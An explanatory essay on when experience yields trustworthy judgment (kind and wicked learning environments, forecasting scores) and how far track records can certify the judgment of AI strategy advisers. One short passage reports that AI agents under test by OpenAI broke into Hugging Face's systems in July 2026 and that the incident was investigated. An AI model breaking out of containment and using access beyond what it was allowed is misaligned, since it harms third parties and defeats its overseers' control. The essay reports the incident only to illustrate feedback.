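# Kind and wicked learning environments and the judgment of AI strategists

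## When experience produces trustworthy judgment

Psychologists have long studied when experience in a field makes a person's judgment reliable. Some professionals with decades of practice make fast, accurate calls that they cannot fully explain, while others with as much experience feel equally sure of themselves but do no better than a novice or a simple formula. Much of the difference comes from whether the setting in which people learn has regular patterns and whether they find out when they are wrong.

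This research also bears on people who advise on artificial intelligence. AI strategy judgment is skill at making high-level decisions about AI, such as which risks to address, which policies, research directions or institutions to back, and when. Ministers, foundation officers and company boards often lack that skill, so they rely on advisers. Suppose one adviser wants a foundation officer to fund technical safety research and another wants her to fund a new regulator. Both are intelligent, well read and certain. The officer cannot redo their reasoning from scratch, so she needs grounds for relying on one of them without checking each piece of advice. Certifying someone's judgment means supplying such grounds. She might look at reputation, years in the field, evident confidence or a record of past predictions. How much weight each deserves depends on how people develop good judgment.

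### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out the standard account of when experience produces trustworthy judgment in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied experts who used it successfully. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

They start from Herbert Simon's account of intuition. Simon and William Chase studied chess masters, who often immediately see a promising move that a weaker player never considers. Simon and Chase estimated that a master remembers 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, learned over about a decade of serious play. When a position matches one of these patterns, a move comes to mind. Simon later wrote that intuition in general is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A cue in the situation gives a person access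 to information in memory, and that information contains the answer.

If that is right, there must be something to recognize, and the person must have had a chance to learn it. Kahneman and Klein therefore set two conditions. First, the environment must have high validity, meaning that cues someone could in principle identify are stably related to later events or to the results of possible actions. Second, the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback.

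Firefighting meets both conditions. Klein and two colleagues studied fire commanders, expecting them to compare two options before acting. The commanders usually came up with only one. They imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work in that building, adjusted it if they saw a flaw, and turned to another option only if they could not easily fix the first. The method works because burning buildings give signs of how the flames will spread and when the structure may collapse, and because the commanders could draw on more than ten years of real and imagined fires.

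The evidence on nurses is more striking because the researchers identified the cues the nurses used. In a 1993 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could spot life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not describe how they did it. By taking them through particular incidents, the researchers drew out a range of signs, some of them new to the medical and nursing literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. In a follow-up study, researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and turned the cues into a training program.

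Stock pickers, by contrast, lack reliable cues to learn from. If public information could predict how well a particular share would do, Kahneman and Klein argue, traders would already have acted on it and the price would reflect it. A trader may therefore have years of practice and prompt feedback and still have nothing to learn from them. This argument rests on how markets work, which is weaker support than a list of cues that someone has found and taught. It is generally hard to tell whether an environment has reliable cues without looking at how well its experts perform. When Philip Tetlock's political experts did no better than newspaper readers at long-range forecasting, Kahneman and Klein blamed the environment, but a lack of usable feedback could have produced the same result.

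People can also fail to develop skill in a perfectly regular environment. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters fighting a fire in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports was unexpectedly damaged. Such a fire follows physical laws as regularly as a house fire does, but the crews had had no opportunity to learn how it behaves.

An environment can have high validity even when outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands but can still learn to tell better bets from worse ones. Kahneman and Klein class both poker and warfare as high-validity environments because the best moves reliably raise the chance of success without guaranteeing it. Poker allows far more practice, though. A regular player sees thousands of hands and learns within minutes how each one ended, while few generals fight more than a handful of wars. So good judgment can improve results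 on average in a field where hardly anyone gets enough practice to acquire it. In such a field, a single good or bad call is weak evidence of an adviser's judgment.

Some environments fall between the burning building and the stock market. Their cues are real but weak, and people tend to do worse in them than simple formulas. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test profiles whether 861 patients, whom others had diagnosed independently, were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a statistical model of each clinician by estimating how much weight they gave each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the models almost always did better than the clinicians they imitated. Each model had no information that its clinician lacked, but it applied the same weights every time, whereas the clinician's judgment of the same evidence varied from one occasion to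 the next.

A later meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues covered 136 comparisons of clinical judgment with mechanical prediction. The mechanical method did better in 63, neither did better in 65, and the clinicians did better in 8. Kahneman and Klein argue that this doesn't prove people are inept, because people generally find simple and valid cues if they get enough experience and fast feedback, and the tasks in these studies were mostly noisy or highly complex.

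### Why confidence is a poor guide

As a young psychologist in the Israel Defense Forces, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training, using field tests and an interview. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do in training and eventually in combat. Statistics from the officer school indicated that the assessments had negligible validity. Even after seeing the statistics, he felt the same confidence with each new candidate. He called this the illusion of validity, which is having more confidence in a judgment than its accuracy justifies.

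This illusion arises because a person's confidence often depends much more on how well the available information hangs together than on how good it is. Several flimsy reports that repeat one another can therefore produce a very firm opinion. A compelling answer can also come to mind when the person has no skill at all. Kahneman and Klein give the example of Julie, a graduating student who could read fluently at the age of four. Asked to guess her grade average, most people immediately think of a figure about as impressive as her early reading. They have answered the easier question of how precocious she was and used that answer for the harder one, although early reading predicts university grades only weakly. This kind of answer feels the same to the person as the nurse's recognition of a sick infant.

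This is bad news for the foundation officer, because people who feel certain tend to present their views assertively, and listeners tend to believe them more than they should. Kahneman and Klein advise relying on the validity of the environment and the person's history of learning its rules, rather than on the person's confidence. They allow a partial exception for weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists, who typically refuse to give judgments outside their competence and know which colleagues to send the question to. These people work with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. Learning the limits of one's skill seems to require much the same conditions as learning the skill itself.

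Professionals often have real skill in some of their tasks and little or none in others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, and they think it is the rule rather than the exception. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed commercially but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. The analyst may never notice, because both tasks draw on the same knowledge of the firm. Slow feedback makes this worse. Finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts may get ample feedback on their short-term judgments, which gives them good reason to be confident in those. Their confidence then spreads to their long-term judgments, because feedback on those is too late, sparse and ambiguous to check it.

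Some psychologists kept finding that experts were poor judges, while others kept finding that they were superb. James Shanteau, in *Competence in experts* (1992), attributed the conflict to differences between the tasks they had studied. The first group had studied clinical psychology and similar behavioral fields, while the second had studied static fields such as physics. His review sorted professions by the performance that researchers had found in them.

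| Good performance | Poor performance | Good in some tasks, poor in others |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

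The professions in the first column tend to have predictable outcomes, plenty of experience, good feedback, and objects of study that don't change while the expert examines them. Most of those in the second column involve predicting what people will do. Auditors appear in the third because they can be expert with hard data, such as accounts receivable, but are much less so with soft data, such as signs of fraud.

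Even a profession that looks uniformly good, though, can be better at some tasks than others. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart found in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) that weather forecasters were highly accurate on temperature and precipitation, agreed closely with one another, and outperformed an operational forecasting model. Kahneman and Klein note that forecasters are less successful with hail.

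The lists also depend on what counts as doing well. Researchers who admire experts usually compare them with their peers, and often rely on colleagues to identify the experts, while researchers who doubt experts compare them with the best statistical use of the same information. An experienced clinician can beat novices and still do worse than the statistical method. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, define expertise partly by superior and reproducible performance, and they caution against studies that choose experts by credentials or reputation and then treat their style of reasoning as the standard. Peer esteem is a reasonable guide to the skill of fire captains, whose colleagues can see how far a fire spread, but it is less reliable where colleagues, like the experts themselves, cannot see results.

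### Kind and wicked learning environments

The stock picker learns nothing from experience, but people can also learn something false from it. The psychologist Robin Hogarth made this the center of his book *Educating Intuition* (2001), using an example from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. In the early twentieth century, a physician at a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid fever in its earliest stages. He believed he could detect the disease by feeling patients' tongues, and his predictions always came true. But he was infecting the patients himself, because he did not wash his hands between examinations. He received plenty of clear feedback, and each new case made him more confident in a skill he did not have.

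Hogarth called a learning environment wicked when feedback on actions or observations is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it connects outcomes to the relevant judgments or actions.

Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer later made the distinction more exact in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (2015). They separate the learning setting, L, where a person picks up information, from the target setting, T, where the person uses it to predict or choose. An environment is kind when the information in L matches the information in T, and wicked when the two systematically fail to match. They work through six cases using one example throughout, a personnel manager who has seen how past applicants' test scores related to their later performance and now uses the test to choose among new applicants.

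Cases A and B are both kind environments. In Case A the match is perfect. Test scores predicted performance exactly in the past and will do so again. In Case B the match is approximate, because chance affects how people perform. High scorers still do better on the whole, but the points on the manager's chart form a cloud instead of a line.

The other four are wicked. In Case C, L is missing some of the information the manager needs. The company hired only applicants who scored above 10, so the manager doesn't know how the low scorers would have done and can't tell whether the test was turning good people away. Survivorship bias works the same way. Failed entrepreneurs drop out of view, and those who remain make starting a business look safer than it is.

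Case D reverses the relationship, so that T covers only part of L. The local university has lowered its admission standards, and the strongest graduates no longer appear among the applicants. The manager does not know this and keeps judging applicants by lessons from the old pool.

In Case E, L and T overlap only in part because something has systematically altered what the manager sees. For example, the company gives new hires excellent mentors, and the manager credits the test for the hires' good performance, which is partly due to the mentoring. The typhoid doctor is also an example of Case E, since his own hands produced the outcomes that confirmed his forecasts. Hogarth and colleagues also include in Case E any situation that combines the missing data of Case C with the unnoticed change of Case D.

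In Case F, L and T have nothing in common. The manager judges applicants by their physical appearance, which has no relation to how well they will do the job.

Random noise does not make an environment wicked. Hogarth and colleagues point out that people can predict worse in a very noisy Case B than in some wicked environments, such as a mild Case C. But more observations bring a person closer to the truth when chance is the only problem, whereas they may not help at all when the mismatch is systematic. The typhoid doctor became more convinced of his error with every patient he touched. Hogarth and colleagues regard a changing environment as wicked in general, probably a Case E, but as kind if the learner can pick up the pattern of change from experience, as people do with the seasons.

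People seldom correct on their own for a mismatch between what they have seen and what they will face. By default they assume the two are similar, which is easy and often good enough. Even people who know they are missing some observations may be unable to adjust for them, because it is unclear even in principle how to do so.

Kindness and validity are therefore separate properties. A roulette wheel is a kind environment, even though its spins can't be predicted. The feedback is immediate and accurate, next week's spins will resemble last week's, and an attentive player learns that no system works. Disease, by contrast, has valid cues, but emergency room staff rarely see how treatment turned out. *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked*, from the business publication Commoncog, reproduces a passage from Hogarth's book in which he calls the emergency room a classic wicked environment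 for this reason. Patients with minor problems go home to their own doctors, and serious cases move to another ward. An emergency physician can therefore practice for years and get little of the information needed to learn which cues matter.

### Wicked problems and ill-structured domains

"Wicked" has an older and different meaning in writing on public policy. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, applied it to social problems that have no definitive and objective solutions, partly because people in a plural society do not share one idea of the public good. They also describe wicked problems as having no definitive formulation, no immediate test of a solution, and solutions that are good or bad rather than true or false.

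Gruetzemacher (2018), in *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, applied this vocabulary to AI. He counts the automation of jobs and the militarization of AI among the "super wicked" problems, a label earlier authors devised for climate change. In such problems, time is running out, no central authority exists, the people trying to end the problem also help cause it, and decision makers favor short-term benefits despite strong evidence of later harm. He considers strategy for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) even more tangled.

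That description, whether or not it fits, concerns the problem and the people who disagree about it, while Hogarth's term concerns the match between a person's experience and what they must now judge. The typhoid ward was a wicked learning environment but not a wicked problem, since everyone agreed that patients should not catch typhoid. Conversely, Gruetzemacher lists tax reform as a wicked problem, yet an official who forecasts next month's tax receipts soon learns the exact figure. The two ideas overlap somewhat, because Rittel and Webber also held that every attempt at a wicked problem is a one-shot operation with no room for trial and error, and anyone working under that constraint will get poor feedback.

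Commoncog uses the term "ill-structured domain", taken from a theory of how experts cope with novelty, for a field in which cases that share a name vary greatly in how they look. Competitive advantage, for example, looks different in almost every company that has it, whereas the method for solving a quadratic equation is always the same. This variety makes general principles less useful and past cases more useful, but it does not prevent a person from finding out how each case ended. Commoncog concludes that someone can work in an ill-structured field and still learn in a fairly kind environment, or work in a well-structured field where feedback is withheld.

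### Scoring predictions

Hogarth's book lists questions people can use to check their own intuitions: how often they have made this kind of judgment, whether they really know their track record, whether the feedback was clear and immediate, whether their own actions could have biased it, and how much was luck. An outsider would like to ask an adviser the same questions, but most advisers could answer them only from memory, and people tend to remember their own record as better than it was. Forecasting partly avoids this problem because it leaves a written record that other people can score.

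A resolvable question is one whose answer will be known by a stated date under stated criteria. "Will this company publish the weights of its next model before the end of 2027?" is resolvable once someone has specified the company, the model and what counts as publishing. "Should governments slow down AI development?" is not resolvable. From here on, a person's track record means their scored results on past resolvable questions.

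One way to assess probability forecasts is by calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the events to which she gave a 70 percent chance happen. Calibration alone does not make forecasts informative. If half of 100 questions turn out "yes", someone who answers 50 percent to all of them is perfectly calibrated, but her answers do not help distinguish the questions that turn out "yes" from those that turn out "no".

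The Brier score also rewards telling the questions apart. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over all the questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ the probability given to question i, and oᵢ its outcome. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. In the invented set, the person who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose a second forecaster gives 0.8 to half of the questions and 0.2 to the rest, and 80 percent of the first half and 20 percent of the second come true. She is just as well calibrated, but her average score is 0.16. A superforecaster is someone organizers have selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, usually measured by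 a score of this kind.

Comparing Brier scores is fair only when people have answered the same questions, since anyone can score close to zero by forecasting only near-certain events, such as the sun rising. The record as a whole is also selective. It contains only questions that somebody could word precisely and whose deadlines have passed, much as the personnel manager's chart in Case C contains only the applicants whom the company hired. For the foundation officer, the track record is the learning setting, and the advice she has to act on is the target.

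## What feedback AI strategists get

As AI strategists, the foundation officer's two advisers predict what AI systems will be able to do and how governments and companies will behave. They also choose research to fund and policies to support, and estimate how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. They get prompt, clear feedback on some of these tasks and almost none on others, so calling the whole field "kind" or "wicked" would hide differences that matter to the officer.

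### Five tasks

The ratings below are rough judgments about how each task works, not measurements.

| Task | Validity | Repetitions | Delay | Clarity of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting AI capabilities | Fairly high for the next year or so, lower after that | Many | Weeks to a year or two | High for a named test, low for broad claims about ability |
| Predicting governments and companies | Moderate for routine decisions, low for rare ones | Many routine decisions, few large ones | Weeks to years | High if the forecaster names a specific event |
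| Choosing research to fund | Uncertain | Hundreds for a large funder, a handful for most advisers | Often two years or more | Moderate on whether a project delivered, low on whether it mattered |
| Choosing policies | Uncertain | Few | Years | Low |
| Judging catastrophic risk | Uncertain | None for the catastrophe itself | Decades, or never | Very low |

Among AI strategists, people who forecast AI capabilities have the best conditions for learning. Developers release new models often, testers score them on benchmarks (standard sets of problems), and past scores give forecasters a trend to extend. Someone who predicts next year's best score on a benchmark will find out whether they were right. A prediction that AI will soon "reason like a scientist" is harder to learn from, because people can disagree about whether it came true. A forecaster can also become good at predicting benchmark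 scores without learning how those scores relate to what AI does in a laboratory or an office.

Predictions about governments and companies can be just as easy to score, such as whether a bill will pass by a certain date. But routine decisions are common, while the ones strategists care about most, such as a treaty between major powers, are rare, so a person may have a long record of predicting committee votes but none of predicting treaties.

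Funders can at least find out whether a project delivered what it promised. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up the outcomes of 23 grants, all at least two years old, from a fund that supports work on AI safety and other long-term concerns. Six projects had done better than expected, five had done about as well as expected, and six had disappointed or failed. Sempere found very little information about the other six, which had received 36 percent of the money. He relied mostly on quick web searches, and when he followed up on some grants, he learned that a few grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done a similar review.

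Even when a grant clearly succeeds, its value can be hard to judge. One of the grants gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. His videos averaged about 20,000 views when he received the grant, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But its value depends on whether the videos lead to more researchers, donors or some wider change in society, which he considered uncertain and difficult to measure.

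Forecasts of a project's success have the same limit. FutureSearch's *using forecasts to inform donation decisions* gives donors automated probability estimates for AI safety proposals, each for one particular outcome. FutureSearch cautions that these estimates are not verdicts on the work. A red flag that barely changes the chance of the forecast outcome gets less attention than a donor should give it.

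People who choose policies have fewer chances to practice. Carrick Flynn, then the main recruiter at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this point in a 2017 post about careers in AI strategy. He wrote that it is hard to pass a law that does the opposite of one you recently lobbied for, and much easier to start an arms race than to stop one. He advised waiting until the strategic picture was clearer before making recommendations, apart from a few safe ones such as funding safety research. A commenter replied that people learn from early mistakes, which do less harm than late ones as long as they are reversible, but admitted that perhaps nobody knows in advance which mistakes are reversible.

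AI strategists get the least feedback on their judgments of catastrophic risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that one adviser puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent a year and another puts it at 10 percent. The first estimate implies a 95 percent chance of five years without a catastrophe, and the second implies a 59 percent chance. If five such years pass, an officer who started out thinking each adviser equally likely to be right should favor the first by only about 62 to 38. A catastrophe would give her much stronger evidence, but too late to use it. Smaller accidents might help, but only if she knows how they relate to large ones.

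### When experience doesn't match the task

These gaps can persist through years of work because what strategists see often differs systematically from what they have to judge. Funders follow the projects they support and usually lose sight of the rest, as the personnel manager in Case C did with rejected applicants. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and expects to make about $1 billion more in 2026 from its main donor alone. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), it says it has learned from watching its grants' effects, helped by private information that grantees share with funders. Few people in the field can have had more feedback than its staff, but the feedback they describe comes from proposals they accepted.

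Other research funders face the same problem. *Does peer review choose the best science?*, from Science in the Classroom, introduces a study of whether expert panels pick the best proposals. The study examined 130,000 applications, all of which had been funded. A sample that large can show whether the panels' favorites did better than the proposals they barely accepted, but not how the rejected ones would have done.

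A bad experience can also keep people from getting more information. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which managers abandon a new process after an early bad result and never try it again. A funder might back one disappointing project on the internal workings of AI models and then avoid the whole subject. She would keep her low opinion of it even if that opinion was wrong.

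Strategists can also overlook a change in what they are judging, as the manager did in Case D. An adviser might have learned how AI developers behave when some were small research groups and others were large businesses. If only the large businesses matter now, his impression of "how AI labs act" is still partly based on the small groups. Experience from other policy fields may also mislead people. Flynn had heard at least minimally plausible arguments that openness and antitrust enforcement might be harmful in AI. He didn't endorse them, but he concluded that rules of thumb that had worked well elsewhere were an unsafe basis for choosing AI policies.

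As Coefficient Giving's staff came to expect advanced AI sooner, they deliberately shifted some of their effort from proposals that came to them to finding gaps, recruiting founders and helping them start new organizations. They report strong success so far. Still, a decade of judging applicants only partly prepares them for choosing founders, and knowing that the task has changed doesn't give them the missing experience. Hogarth and colleagues treat predictions beyond the range of past data as another form of Case C.

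Strategists also change the outcomes they are trying to predict (Case E). Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, give the example of a waiter who thinks he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. If good service brings good tips, his predictions come true even if he can't tell who tips well. Funders do something similar when they give their chosen projects money, advice and introductions. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers help some grantees make key hires and focus especially on expanding the best performers.

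Investments can make an adviser's record look better than her judgment, but successful warnings can make it look worse. Suppose an adviser warns that criminals will use a new model to attack hospitals, the developer adds safeguards, and no attacks follow. The adviser may have prevented them, or she may have been wrong from the start, but anyone scoring her prediction would mark it wrong either way.

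### How a funder can look skilled by choosing at random

Missing cases and self-fulfilling choices are especially misleading together. *Confidence in Judgment* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1978) shows how, using a formal model of why people stay confident in judgments that have little validity. In the model, a person's results depend on their ability to judge, the share of candidates who would have succeeded anyway (the base rate), and the share the person accepts (the selection ratio). Results also depend on the effect of acceptance itself, such as the extra help that a new employee or grantee receives. Over a wide range of conditions, people with poor judgment get enough good results to become overconfident and stay that way.

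In a hypothetical case, a funder receives 200 proposals and picks 40 by drawing names from a hat. Half of the projects would succeed without her money, and 70 percent would succeed with it. On average, 28 of her 40 projects succeed. Twenty of those would have succeeded anyway, and eight succeed because of the grants. None of the 28 is due to her choice of projects, since another random 40 would do as well on average. She sees only the 70 percent success rate, so she can't tell how much of it is due to her grants or her choices.

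Another funder is skilled at picking projects, but his grants make no difference to whether they succeed. He chooses from the same pool of 200 projects as she did, 100 of which will succeed, and 28 of the 40 he picks succeed.

| | Random choice, helpful grants | Skilled choice, useless grants |
|---|---|---|
| Successes among 40 funded projects | 28 (70%) | 28 (70%) |
| Successes among 160 rejected projects | 80 (50%) | 72 (45%) |

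The two have identical records on the projects they funded. Following up the rejected projects would not tell the two apart either, because in both cases the funded projects did much better than the rest. To find out whether her judgment adds anything, the funder would have to fund some projects she would normally turn down and see whether they do as well as her favorites. The waiter could likewise serve some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, but if his predictions are right, he would lose money. Einhorn and Hogarth point out that people often face this conflict between getting good results now and learning how to get better ones, and that understanding the problem may not persuade them to run the test.

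A funder's success rate also depends on the base rate and the selection ratio. If 90 percent of the projects would succeed anyway, a random choice of 40 yields 36 successes on average, even when the grants do nothing. If two funders have the same modest skill, the one who can accept only a few of many proposals will usually have a higher success rate than the one who must accept most of them. Differences between funders' records can therefore reflect their applicant pools and budgets as well as their judgment.

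Einhorn and Hogarth describe experiments by William Estes in which people who watched simulated opinion polls remembered the results as counts rather than probabilities. To turn a count into a probability, people must also pay attention to the times when something didn't happen, which takes extra effort. A funder can easily recall 28 projects that went well, but she is less likely to think about the 80 successes among the proposals she rejected, even if she could find out about them.

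Real funders may choose better than chance, but a success rate among funded projects can't show that they do. Sempere's finding that 11 of 23 grants did at least as well as expected has this limitation, and it also depends on how much he expected of them.

### Prestige and "disentanglement"

When results are hard to read, people look for other signs of skill, such as a famous employer or the respect of colleagues. If those signs are unrelated to good judgment, the officer is like the manager in Case F, who hired people for their looks. Prestige in AI strategy is probably a better sign of judgment than looks are, but how much better depends on what people have to do to earn it.

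Flynn's post gives an unusually frank account of how one recruiter tried to recognize talent. He thought the field most lacked people who could do what he called disentanglement research. Many questions in AI strategy, such as how an arms race might begin or how countries could come to trust one another, are too broad and poorly defined for ordinary research methods to get far. Someone first has to break them into parts that other researchers can study. Ben Garfinkel, who commented on a draft, suggested the example of working out the plausible ways AI might develop and how their policy implications differ. AI might improve gradually, as industrial technology did, or jump suddenly from roughly present abilities to far greater ones. Once someone has laid out such possibilities clearly, economists, lawyers and engineers can work on them separately.

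Flynn had tried this work himself and, by his own account, failed. He came to think that the aptitude for it is rare and doesn't correlate strongly with other talents or expertise. The only good way he knew to identify it in advance was past success at the same kind of work, though he found it fairly easy to recognize when someone had done the work well. He said he could appreciate the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work, for example, as he might a great novel, without understanding how to produce one.

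But readers can recognize that an analysis is clear and original long before anyone knows whether it divided the problem into the right parts. A commenter with experience of the medical establishment objected that if ten clever outsiders tried to list all the possible explanations of how it works, they would produce nonsense that an experienced insider could refute in minutes. Since AI strategy depends heavily on governments and companies, he thought the field might need people who had worked in them more than it needed people who were good at untangling concepts.

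If he is right, the audience matters a great deal, because readers who know as little about governments as the author does may admire a mistaken analysis, and their admiration becomes part of the author's record of success. Sempere's review offers some support for relying on past work, because grantees who had already done the kind of thing they applied to do seemed to do significantly better. But Sempere could check for videos, papers and events, while the success Flynn had in mind exists mainly in the opinion of other strategists, who get little feedback themselves.

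### Three events and the lessons people drew

Strategists can also learn from public events, but the lesson is rarely obvious. Einhorn and Hogarth, citing the psychologist Berndt Brehmer, note that outside the laboratory people may not know that there is anything to learn, what it is, or whether they have learned it. They ask what, if anything, the United States learned from the Vietnam War.

American controls on chip exports are a good example from AI. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American models of the time. Opponents took this as proof that the controls had failed, since a Chinese company had built a strong model anyway. Supporters took it as proof that the controls were needed, because the competition was close and a company that could do this much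 with limited chips might do far more with plenty.

The release disproved some predictions, such as the claim that no Chinese company would get so close by early 2025. But the controls could have slowed Chinese developers without stopping them, and the release date alone doesn't show how much sooner DeepSeek would have succeeded if there had been no controls. Chinese companies had also been able to buy chips before the United States tightened its rules, so a model from early 2025 was a poor test of what the tighter rules would eventually do. Supporters and opponents of the controls could both have become more confident after the release.

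In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reversal gave clear feedback to anyone who had put a probability on the pledge lasting. It is also evidence against relying on voluntary pledges when competition is intense, although it is only one pledge by one company.

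The change is much weaker evidence about whether people were right to support Anthropic's pledge in the first place. While it lasted, the pledge might have led Anthropic to develop safeguards earlier or encouraged other companies to make their own commitments. It might also have weakened the case for binding laws by making them seem less necessary. The change also doesn't show whether a pause would have made the world safer, which depends partly on whether rivals would have followed Anthropic's example or overtaken it.

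The break-in at Hugging Face produced faster and more specific feedback. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision.) About six weeks later, OpenAI and METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published reports on the incident. For engineers who contain AI systems during tests, this is close to a kind environment, because the failure was definite, they learned of it quickly, and investigators could trace how it happened.

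The same incident is weak feedback on whether to slow AI development. One strategist might argue that companies should slow down because they can't reliably contain the systems they already have. Another might answer that engineers find and repair weaknesses by testing real systems, so slowing down would also delay those repairs. To choose between these arguments, the officer would need to know how well containment methods will keep up with more capable systems, what the downsides of delay would be and how competitors would respond. Even a thorough investigation of a break-in can't provide most of that information.

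### Does faster progress improve feedback?

These three events took place within about 18 months. In its post, Coefficient Giving calls the current pace of technological change unprecedented and says that many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expect AI to take over all AI research and development within a year or two. If more happens each year, strategists have more predictions to score and more surprises to learn from, but the lessons may also go out of date sooner.

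Which effect is stronger depends on how long feedback takes compared with how long the lesson stays useful. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a funder learns how a grant turned out after two years. In a slow-moving field, the lesson might hold for six years from the time of the grant, leaving her four years to use it. If the lesson holds for only 18 months, it is out of date before she learns it. Making more grants won't help, because all the results will arrive too late.

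Faster AI progress shortens the wait for feedback on some tasks but not others. When developers release models more often, capability forecasters learn sooner whether they were right. But better models don't make legislatures pass laws faster, and it still takes years to see whether a new institution works. The pace of AI progress in 2025 and 2026 has therefore probably made the environment kinder for people who forecast AI capabilities and more wicked for those who choose research programs and policies.

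Even capability forecasters benefit from feedback only if they can learn the pattern of change, as people do with the seasons. A steady trend in test scores makes that possible, but unexpected events make it difficult. Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of the carmaker Chrysler, which had recently made large losses. The best prediction was a return to normal if the losses were bad luck in a stable business, but even larger losses if management and the market were deteriorating. A surprising jump in AI ability poses the same problem, since it may be a one-off or the start of a faster trend. A forecaster who sees several new models a year can soon check which it was, but an adviser who has used the jump to justify a ten-year research program may have to wait much longer to learn whether the program was a good idea.

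When the same person forecasts AI developments and advises on policy, confidence in one can spread to the other, as Kahneman and Klein warned. An adviser who correctly predicts a string of model releases has good reason to trust her next prediction of that kind. She may also feel surer about which laws governments should pass, although she has learned very little about that.

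## The view that a forecasting record cannot certify AI strategy judgment

Several critics think the foundation officer would be making a mistake if she hired whichever adviser has the better forecasting record, at least for the questions she cares about most. They accept that a record can show skill at ordinary forecasting, but they doubt that anyone can forecast the distant course of AI. They also think that ordinary predictions would not identify someone who could, even if such a person existed.

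### Luck and long-range prediction

Kahneman and Klein treat long-term political forecasting, like stock picking, as very nearly a zero-validity task, one in which no available cue predicts the outcome. They ask readers to imagine that the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody can say how. The long-run effects of AI could depend on accidents just as small.

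Some people will have excellent records even at a task that involves no skill. Suppose 1,000 advisers each predict ten yes-or-no events by tossing a coin. On average, one of them gets all ten right and about ten more get nine right. Kahneman and Klein warn that lucky people like these are prone to an illusion of skill, and an officer who sees only their results could easily share that illusion.

One way to tell luck from skill is to check whether the same people keep doing well. Kahneman (2011), in *Don’t Blink! The Hazards of Confidence*, describes doing this for a firm that had given him eight years of results for about 25 investment advisers. He ranked the advisers for each year and calculated the correlation between the rankings for each of the 28 pairs of years. Skilled advisers would have ranked high repeatedly, but the average correlation was 0.01, which meant the firm had been paying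 bonuses for luck. Its executives didn't dispute this when he told them, and he is fairly sure they carried on as before.

The officer could run the same check on advisers who have answered hundreds of short-term questions, and she might well find real skill. In a comment published with Tetlock's *How to Win at Forecasting*, Kahneman wrote that accurate political prediction is possible to some degree in the near term. But she can't run the check on forecasts of what AI will have done to the world by 2050, because none of them has come due.

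### Elections, aliens and a trillion forecasts

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a similar doubt about estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Their essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, draws its evidence from how people test forecasters. They imagine someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who says, without giving evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. Her record shouldn't make anyone expect aliens, because an alien landing is too unlike an election for her skill to carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction caused by AI is just as unlike the events on which forecasters have built their records.

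Their second point, which holds even if skill does carry over, is that scoring rules barely penalize a forecaster for exaggerating very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F reports it exactly. G does too, except that she never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the two answer different questions, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts from each to be 95 percent sure that F had the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would still take around a hundred million.

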